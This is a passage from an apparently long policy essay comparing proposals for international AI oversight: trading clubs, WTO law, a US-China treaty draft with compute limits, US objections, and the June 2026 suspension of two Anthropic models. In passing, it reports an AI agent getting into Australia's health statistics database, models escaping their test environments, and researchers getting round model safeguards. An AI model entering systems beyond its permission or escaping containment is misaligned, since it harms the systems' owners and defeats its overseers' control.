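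Macron's condition differs from the IAIO plan mainly in that it would apply to companies rather than states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could all meet it today, although their government has not signed. Under the IAIO plan, they would be shut out until the United States had a certificate. Macron's approach may therefore achieve more when a state refuses to join anything, because companies can accept the rules without waiting for their government. But the government could still forbid them to admit foreign evaluators, and they would then have to choose between obeying it and keeping their access to the market.

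Signatories would also need to be willing to go without the products they excluded. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic took them offline. Macron called the decision "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the G7 then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models. The United States controlled access, and the Europeans were asking for it. Macron replied that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment. He has a point, since American developers want foreign revenue, but a European ban on the best American models would immediately hurt European companies.

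### Tracing the AI inside a product

Buyers cannot tell by looking at wood whether it was sustainably harvested, so the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that sets forestry standards, has separate certification bodies check each company that handles the wood. Buyers would also be unable to tell by looking at software whether an uncertified AI model helped write it, and this problem may affect far more products. If the club's rule covers any AI used in a product's development, it would apply to a bridge whose engineers checked their calculations with a chatbot.

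Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that control frameworks would have to evolve. They point to techniques for marking who owns a digital file and showing that nobody has tampered with it. These marks would help an honest seller prove where a model came from, but a dishonest seller could remove or omit them. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because a company can download one for free, adjust it and rename it.

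A narrower rule would be more workable. Members could apply it only to AI models sold as products and to products that run a model, and concentrate on the relatively few developers that sell frontier models on a large scale. Ordinary goods made with the help of uncertified AI would then enter freely, so a state would lose less by staying outside the club.

### Whether trade law allows the ban

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have generally agreed not to treat like products differently because of the member they come from. A ban on software from uncertified states appears to discriminate in this way. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that the ban could be lawful even if trade law applies to AI products, which they consider open to debate.

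The legal case for restricting market access rests partly on exceptions for measures that are necessary to protect life or health. A government can use these exceptions only if its measure is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The IAIO could help by supplying international standards, since WTO rules on technical barriers give preference to these over standards that a country sets for itself. The exceptions arguably also cover a ban based on how a product was made rather than on the product itself.

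Security exceptions also let a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels may review whether a state is facing the kind of emergency it claims. A separate exception covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace. It would protect states that carried out a Security Council embargo, but a club acting on its own initiative could not rely on it.

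Under the exceptions for life and health, the dispute would probably depend on whether the ban was necessary. WTO panels weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, and they ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The obvious alternative for the accounting company to suggest is that the importing state test its software instead of rejecting it because of the company's government. The club could answer that testing the finished product does not show whether the company guards its weights against theft, or what else it is training. That answer is reasonable if the company is a frontier developer, but poor if it is a small firm that only adapts other people's models. Macron's condition would be easier to defend, provided that it applied equally to domestic and foreign companies.

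Even a clear breach of WTO rules might go unresolved. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore prevent a final ruling by appealing. The excluded state might then retaliate without waiting for a ruling.

### How the club looks to poorer states

A government with no AI regulator may see the plan as a barrier that rich countries have built to protect their own industries. The first six states to sign the Paris Call all have high incomes. Under the stricter import rule, a small software exporter could lose its foreign customers because its government had not set up a licensing system for frontier models, even if nobody in the country had trained one. The looser rule would spare this exporter as long as it used models from certified states.

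Trager and colleagues reply that the IAIO should help such states to qualify. It could monitor their companies for them, at a lower cost than a national agency, and send experts to help them build their own agency. The IAIO or another organisation would also share safe AI technology. Countries have given similar help in aviation. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

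This help would make joining easier, but it would not make the terms equal. A state that used the monitoring service would let international staff examine its companies, while states with their own regulators would keep them out. The plan also suggests that the countries with the most advanced AI industries might hold reserved seats on the IAIO's board, as leading nuclear states do at the IAEA. Other states would have seats too, but the main sellers of AI would have a large say in who else could sell it. Poorer states could set their own entry conditions, and Mottley wants Barbados to do so by requiring a right to switch off the models it buys. But a developer needs customers in Barbados much less than a Barbadian company needs customers in Europe.

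## The case for a coalition led by the United States and China

A state excluded from a trading club can look for chips and customers elsewhere, and it would probably turn first to whichever of the two leading AI powers was not in the club. If the United States and China both belonged, the excluded state would have no comparable alternative. Supporters of a coalition led by both therefore want the two to agree first, and then to bring in or restrain everyone else.

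Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted a treaty on this model in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Their agreement would stop anyone from building ASI until researchers know how to do so safely, which may take decades. Its members would give up far more than those of a UN agency or a trading club, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

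In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. An agreement between the two powers would gain some time, but the halt could last only if it also covered non-members. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join, given the two countries' influence. The coalition could offer states that joined security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that refused.

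### Limits on training, chips and research

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits training compute. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the speed the draft gives for an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. They assume the chips run at full speed, so real training would take longer.

| Compute used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
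|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week | Under two minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | One week to two years | Two minutes to three hours |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over two years | Over three hours |

Trager and colleagues also used 10^24 FLOP in their plan for certifying states, but only as an example of a threshold above which developers would need a licence. As a ban, it is very strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but developers could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Exceptions would be possible for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

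Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility declared by its government and monitored by inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Governments would have 120 days to find clusters above this limit and bring them under monitoring, though private owners could keep their chips. Someone who hid a cluster just below the chip limit would need at least two years to reach the training limit. A very large data centre could reach it in an afternoon, so inspectors have to be in place before training starts.

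Better algorithms would gradually undermine both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could produce a model as capable as one that took 10^24 FLOP at the start. Members would therefore also ban research towards more capable general models. Non-members matter even if they have few chips, because a small group of their researchers could publish a better training method. This would weaken the limits in every member state, and no chip embargo would prevent it.

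### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council could act only if both countries agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that tracks chips and proposes changes to the limits. The head of that body could change a limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

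The two powers could also veto individual training runs. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government would have to submit the training code and data for review. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both physically present at the training facility, would then have to approve the run in writing. For example, a Brazilian company training a mid-sized language model would normally need both signatures.

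Another draft treaty accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This treaty also limits training compute, chip clusters and research, but gives other states much more say. Its council has 15 seats. The five permanent members of the Security Council hold one each, and all the parties elect the other ten for two-year terms, with a fair spread across regions. Nobody has a veto. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, while appointing or recalling the director-general takes two-thirds. With every member present, eight votes would be enough to send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over the objections of both governments.

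The book's version would be easier for other states to accept but harder for the United States and China, whose participation matters most. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that an agreement is quicker to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change. They allow for more members, though the United States and China would presumably have to agree on each one.

### What non-members would face

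Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues reserves for members the AI chips and chip factories that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. It also commits each member to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" that other members take to prevent ASI development in non-member states. Only members have duties, as treaty law requires, but much of what they must do is directed at non-members.

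If the government that hosts the data centre in the opening case refused to join, members would first refuse to sell it AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would try to stop smuggling. With the United States and China both enforcing this, the host would struggle to expand or replace its hardware, although its existing chips would keep working. Members could then turn to diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If pressure failed and they found that the project was working towards ASI, they could disrupt it by other means, which in principle could include cyberattacks, sabotage or military strikes.

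Under Article II, members would assume that any development that broke the training limits without authorisation was aimed at ASI. This shifts the burden of proof to the host, much as the club's certificate does, but failing to meet it could have far worse consequences than a lost sale. A government that trained a large language model for its schools might come under suspicion for a training run no bigger than those behind many models already in use.

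Taiwan, the main maker of AI chips, would again be a special case, because China claims it and is unlikely to accept it as a party. Read literally, Article I would deny Taiwan the use of its most advanced chip factories. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Other governments that cannot or will not ratify an AI treaty might accept inspectors in the same way.

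Scher and colleagues take the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, but their coalition would have to prevent proliferation more reliably. They credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, and note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, while North Korea did so after leaving. They compare the danger of a single ASI built by a non-member to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, even one such failure would be unacceptable, although nuclear diplomacy has survived four.

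### Why restraint might be rational for both powers

The United States and China would have to want such an agreement before they could impose it on other states. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the law and security website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country.

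If winning the race to build ASI is itself dangerous enough, each side does better to hold back when the other does. Many people instead see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state values being the only one to build ASI at 10, mutual restraint at 5 and a catastrophe at −100, and that *c* is the probability that building ASI ends in catastrophe. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 10(1 − *c*) − 100*c*, or 10 − 110*c*, so restraint is better once *c* is above about 4.5 per cent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. With these values, a government that accepted that figure would do better to hold back as long as its rival did too.

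If the rival races anyway, holding back offers little protection, because the rival's model could cause the same catastrophe. The best response may then be to race as well. This version of the game has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. A government will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other is doing the same, which is why verification matters so much to the coalition.

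The conclusion depends heavily on what leaders believe about the danger. A president who put *c* at 1 per cent would value racing at 8.9 and restraint at 5. Mutual restraint would also be worth less than 5 to both powers if a non-member state might build ASI while they held back. The argument for restraint between two powers therefore assumes that they can also restrain everyone else.

### The incident channel and the November dialogue

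So far the two governments have agreed on much less. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and decided to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House gave no starting date for the channel, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), and it remained unclear which incidents it would cover and what each side would have to share.

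The channel could still be useful. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent inside the other's critical infrastructure was an accident and not an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to tell the other. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for more than a telephone line, including deadlines for reporting, consequences for a side that fails to report, and a voice for more countries.

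Expectations were modest before the November meetings. On 10 November Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that their interests "will not always coincide" (The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters the same day that the two sides had held technical conversations but that he had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

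Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it.

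The dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but there is no public confirmation that it took place. It would have been the second round by the count of China's commerce ministry, which regards an exchange during September's trade talks as the first (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Since the trade negotiators also run the AI dialogue, a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily delay it.

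The announced terms do not limit training or chips or mention what the two powers might do about other states. The closest thing to such a provision is Bessent's statement that later talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Scher and colleagues would also start small, with transparency and confidence-building measures, and add obligations as political will grew. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

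### Whether other states would accept two rulers

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China alone could change the limits that some 190 governments would live under. The council could invite other governments to its discussions, but they would have no vote. The halt would also preserve the two countries' existing advantages, since their companies own many of the large models that would remain in use. A state could not escape the limits by declining to join, because it would then lose access to chips.

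The main restriction would bind the United States and China too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons that the others must forgo, but under this agreement neither leading country could train an AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP. These two would also give up the most by stopping. Smaller states might prefer a halt to a race that endangers them and over which they have no say.

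This reply supports the limits better than the council. If ASI is a danger to everyone, every country has a reason to accept the same rules, but that does not explain why two should decide on changes to them. China may not want the arrangement either. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but said the UN should have the central role in AI governance (Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). A compromise could keep the two vetoes for decisions about American and Chinese facilities and give the other members a vote on everything else.

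### The danger of escalation

Suppose the coalition has cut off chips to the host state, but training continues, so members sabotage the data centre's power supply. The host could retaliate with cyberattacks on members' data centres or call on an ally for help. If members then bombed the building, they might start a war to stop a project whose purpose they could not confirm. Several states with nuclear weapons, including Russia, India and Pakistan, could be outside the coalition, and an attack on one of them could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

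Some features of the draft would make such a crisis more likely. A large data centre could pass the training limit within hours, so members that wanted to prevent this would have to act on suspicion, before training began. The draft has a dispute procedure meant to reduce unnecessary action, but only the parties commit to using it. A host government outside the agreement would have no assured way to contest the accusation. Members would also have promised not to impede each other's reasonable measures, which might make it hard for a cautious government to restrain a more aggressive one.

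To reduce the risk of war, Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so that a run slightly above it would not produce ASI and members would have time to negotiate. They suggest that an early chip embargo might prevent a confrontation altogether. They also think members could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage, and that a credible threat to do so would deter others from trying to build ASI. They consider the remaining risk of war smaller than the risk of letting someone build ASI.

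These answers are fairly convincing for a host that imports its chips and has no powerful ally, but not for a nuclear-armed state, because a threat to bomb its data centres would hardly be credible. The coalition would have to persuade nuclear-armed states to join, and Scher and colleagues accept that such states will join only if it serves their interests. Only governments that already believe ASI is likely to be catastrophic will accept the argument that war is the smaller risk. Members could reduce the danger by opening the dispute procedure to non-members and offering the host an inspection before taking any action beyond sanctions, whether or not the law would allow such action.

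### Dependence on two rivals

If an American company ran the data centre for the host government, the United States might refuse to let the council act. The coalition would then face much the same problem as the Security Council, though with two vetoes instead of five. China could still act alone, and the United States would have promised not to impede it if the measures were reasonable. But the United States would probably dispute that China's measures were reasonable, and the coalition's two leaders would be in conflict over a non-member.

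The United States and China already compete over data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. According to TechRadar, the rules cover overseas data centres that rent computing capacity to Chinese organisations. China objected. In a coalition, the two governments would have to police these same data centres together.

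Their cooperation also depends a good deal on the current leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The trade truce between their countries runs only until 10 January 2027, but the AI agreement might have to last for decades.

Rivals have nonetheless limited their most dangerous weapons before. The United States and Russia carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement for countries that distrust each other, and each power would verify compliance with its own inspectors and intelligence services as well as through the technical body. This addresses the fear of secret cheating well but does less about open withdrawal. When Russia suspended its participation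 in New START, neither side could add large numbers of missiles quickly. If the United States or China left this agreement, its largest data centres could pass the training limit the same day.

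## The case against any global oversight body

The United States, one of the two governments that would have to lead such a coalition, opposes any global oversight of AI and objects on principle to an international regulator. Other sceptics have reasons that have little to do with American policy. Some think AI raises too many different problems for one agency, and some think that people who want to copy the IAEA have misread nuclear history. Each of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong.

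### The American position

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) is the fullest account of the American view. It is a speech that the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave in New Delhi in February. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. He argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that centralised control in the name of safety would make tyrannical use of AI more likely. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks would protect the leading companies and shut developing countries out. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades.

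The worry about central control is the strongest of these points. If one country regulates AI badly, others can see the results and choose differently. A mistake by a global regulator would apply everywhere at once, and no electorate could vote the regulator out. Governments that use AI to watch their own citizens would probably have seats on its board. These are strong objections to a body that licenses models or writes binding rules, but much weaker objections to one that only inspects and reports.

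Kratsios offered American AI exports as an alternative to global oversight. American companies would build AI infrastructure that the buying country would own, and American lenders and a World Bank fund would help poorer countries pay for it. A new branch of the Peace Corps would send volunteers with technical skills.

He made the same argument at the Security Council in September, saying that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reported that he wanted each country to legislate for its own people and build its own expertise and institutions, with international cooperation focused on sharing best practices. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said Washington had already worked with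 leading developers on testing new capabilities, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, and clarified which law enforcement tools apply to harmful uses.

The US position has hardly changed. Kratsios told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)).

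Washington still cooperates on narrower terms. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, sees possible benefits in coordinating with allies on certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States also signed the New Delhi summit declaration, along with 91 countries and international organisations. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States had not joined the equivalent statement in Paris a year earlier.

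### How much an American refusal settles

National regulation copes poorly with harm that begins abroad. *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, an article in the newsletter Nonzero, raised this problem in response to Kratsios's 2025 speech, giving the examples of a pandemic from a bioweapon made abroad with AI's help and a cyberthreat that copies itself across borders. Kratsios's advice would not have helped Australia much when an OpenAI agent got into its health statistics database. Australia could fine OpenAI for what happened on Australian systems, but it could not send anyone to the United States to examine how the company tests its agents. Sharing good practice helps only if the other government adopts it.

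The American refusal to join would leave a universal body weak, but it does not support the American argument that such a body is a bad idea. The United States cannot reasonably justify staying out by citing a failure that its own absence would cause.

Few governments seem to share Washington's objection in principle. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI as it is with the approach of even Xi. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, though it has not offered to admit inspectors. American policy could also change. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. If so, it makes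 sense to draft a plan beforehand, even one that no American president would sign today.

### One agency or many

Ryan Nabil, a technology policy specialist at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single AI agency would have to deal with problems that have little in common. This objection would hold even if every government were willing to join. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition threatens civil liberties, and the concentration of AI in a few countries is a problem of economic development. People who know how to verify a weapons treaty are unlikely to know how to help a poor country train engineers.

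He wants existing UN bodies to take on the parts of AI they understand. The International Telecommunication Union could do more on technical standards, for example, and expert working groups could help governments assess risks at home. He favours voluntary frameworks over rules the UN tries to impose. Since there would be almost nothing to join, this would change very little for a state that stays outside.

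Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with no single authority above them. Climate policy works this way. Governments negotiate under a UN convention, a scientific panel assesses the research, separate funds pay for projects, and groups of cities and banks organise themselves. Klein and Patrick think the form suits AI for three reasons:

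- Different institutions can work at the same time on science, access to the technology and military use.
- Membership can vary with the subject, so a few capable states can move ahead on one issue while the whole UN takes part in another.
- Governments can start with declarations and shared norms, without waiting years for a treaty.

This has held up well as a forecast. By late 2026 there were a UN scientific panel and dialogue, a European convention, the Paris Call and a planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing, and none of them had authority over the others. But none could inspect a data centre. Klein and Patrick themselves warn that a fragmented system can leave gaps and make it harder to hold governments accountable. The government hosting the data centre in the opening case could attend the dialogue, sign a declaration and adopt some technical standards without ever facing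 an inspection.

Klein and Patrick also warn of forum shopping, in which a government that dislikes one body's rules turns to another body or founds a rival. They think this is especially common between adversaries such as the United States and China. With several bodies, a state may join some and not others, and it can point to the memberships that burden it least.

The breadth of AI issues is not an argument against a narrow agency. An authority confined to the most powerful AI projects, as OpenAI's founders proposed, would leave facial recognition and development aid to other bodies. Klein and Patrick count collective security among the four main tasks of the regime complex they propose, and accept that some tasks may need entirely new institutions. Nabil also accepts that new bodies may become necessary in the long term. A small inspectorate for frontier AI could be part of the system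 they describe.

Nabil's better objection to a narrow agency is that governments disagree about the danger. China, Russia and the United States broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons harms international security, but they have no such agreement about the long-term risks of AI. He points out that even a non-binding General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 drew five votes against, including India's and Russia's, while China, Israel and Turkey were among those that abstained.

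A more recent UN vote was also divided. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian technology site CNews reported that Russia had proposed the text with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Some governments may have voted against the sponsors as much as the substance, so the result is weaker evidence of disagreement about risk than it seems. It does show how easily an AI text at the UN becomes a contest between blocs.

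### Whether nuclear history is a useful guide

A 2026 analysis in *Foreign Affairs* disputes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, on which much of the case for inspectors rests. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the analysis, lists three differences. Inspectors can track and count nuclear material far better than the components of an AI system, since people can copy, transfer and adapt a model. Governments built nuclear weapons under strict control, whereas private companies with strong commercial motives develop AI. Nuclear technology has fairly well-defined uses, while AI is useful in almost every sector.

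The copying of AI models is less of a problem for a body that monitors training, because its inspectors could count chips instead of models. Private ownership need not keep inspectors out, since IAEA inspectors already visit reactors owned by Japanese power companies. But private companies make AI harder to keep up with, because they change their methods within months and far outnumber uranium enrichment plants.

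The objection that AI has many uses is harder to answer. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and a high figure is grounds for suspicion. An inspector can use a FLOP count to learn how large a training run was, but not whether the model will be used to design medicines or break into banks, and it may be used for both. A compute limit would therefore restrict much harmless work as well as dangerous work. Governments would give up more civilian benefits by accepting strict limits on AI than they did by renouncing nuclear weapons, which have little civilian use.

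The analysis also disputes how well the nuclear system itself worked. In 1963 President Kennedy estimated that 15 to 25 states might become nuclear powers within a decade, and only nine have the weapons now. Supporters of the IAEA model see this as a success for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, but many governments stopped for other reasons:

- South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure, which combined security guarantees and market access with threats to withdraw military support.
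- Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes.
- Sweden and Switzerland found the cost too high.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies.

The four states that built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty were determined enough to resist pressure from powerful states. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. On this reading, powerful states were the main restraint on outsiders, and inspectors played a supporting part.

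If that is right, an AI body could not expect to restrain a non-member by its own authority. The history is weaker evidence against relying on a coalition of powerful states, which could use the same mixture of protection, trade and threats. Inspectors would still have a role, because a government applying such pressure needs to know whether the programme has stopped.

AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima, according to the analysis. Developers have disclosed that models escaped their test environments, but these incidents have caused no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives, so they are unlikely to sustain political support for a demanding oversight system. This is a reason to doubt that governments will act soon, but the analysis does not recommend waiting for a disaster. It is an argument for designing a system around AI's own features instead of copying the IAEA,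 so it only partly supports the case against all global oversight.

### The suspension of June 2026

The American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan has a recent counterpart in AI, where the US government cut off users worldwide without a treaty. Rasser (2026) describes the episode in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary. On 12 June 2026, about a day after the discovery, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30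 June, after 18 days.

Users abroad lost the models without having a say in the decision. Americans lost access too, but they could complain to a government they elect. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company could not have told users exactly what was wrong. A foreign business that had built its product on Fable 5 had to switch to another model or wait without knowing how long.

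The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law and on rules that treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March after it sought limits on how its models could be used.

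Sceptics of a global body can fairly cite the episode as evidence for national action. The US government acted within a day on a technical warning that an international agency might have debated for months. But its order worked because Anthropic is an American company. It would not have reached a model that a foreign company had trained in the data centre from the opening case, except perhaps through American chips or cloud services. The order also revealed nothing about what was happening inside foreign facilities, and a government can use this kind of power much more easily to deny foreigners a product than to find out what they are building.

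### Dependence on the host government

Kratsios said at the New Delhi summit that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. Under a purely national system, the government that hosts the developers decides what these people may use and how safe it must be. Guterres objected at the same summit that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that some major powers were trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews. China would gain from weaker American control, but governments that don't trust China can still share its complaint.

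Washington advises dependent states against the obvious response, which is to build their own AI. On 23 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Helberg (2026) warned governments in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that rebuilding at home what already existed elsewhere would keep them a generation behind. Two days later he urged them to pursue "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The advice makes economic sense, since few countries could afford to build every layer themselves, but it does not protect them from another letter like Lutnick's.

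Kratsios has a partial answer, because the exports he promotes include infrastructure that the buyer owns. A country running an open-weight American model in its own data centre would have noticed no change in June. But developers keep many of their best models on their own servers, and a country that wants to use those has to accept that the developer's home government can withdraw them.

Joining a global body would not necessarily remove this dependence. The United States could join and still restrict exports unless the treaty limited its right to do so, and it would be unlikely to sign such a treaty. Rasser proposes a national remedy, in which Congress would create an agency to review the security of frontier models and would work towards mutual recognition with allies. The agency would have defined emergency powers and protection against capture by industry. Foreign users could then expect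 future suspensions to follow a known procedure, but governments that are not US allies would still have no say in them.

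## Can international law bind a state that has not joined?

The members of an AI treaty cannot extend its duties to a state that has not joined without that state's consent. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out this rule, and articles 35 to 38 give the details.

Under article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty provision creates an obligation for an outside state only if the parties intended it to and the state accepts the obligation in writing. A non-member government that attended an AI body's meetings, praised its standards and even followed them would still have no obligation to the body. Article 36 lets an outside state use a right that the treaty offers it, but only on the treaty's conditions. If the body gave outsiders its safety tests in return for reports of serious incidents, a government that used the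 tests would have to report. Under article 37, an outside state can revoke an obligation it has accepted only if the parties agree, unless they had arranged otherwise. A non-member that promised in writing to admit inspectors could therefore find it harder to withdraw that promise than a member would find it to leave a treaty that allows withdrawal on three months' notice.

A treaty generally cannot bind a state without its consent. This rule rests on state sovereignty and independence but is not absolute, according to *Article 34*, a chapter in a commentary on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The UN's International Law Commission later drafted a similar rule for treaties that involve international organisations. Its members hardly questioned the principle and argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions, according to *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025). For an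 AI body, the main ways around the rule are the UN Charter and customary law. Members can also use their own jurisdiction over companies and exports. This does not bind the outside state but may achieve much of the same result.

### The Security Council's powers

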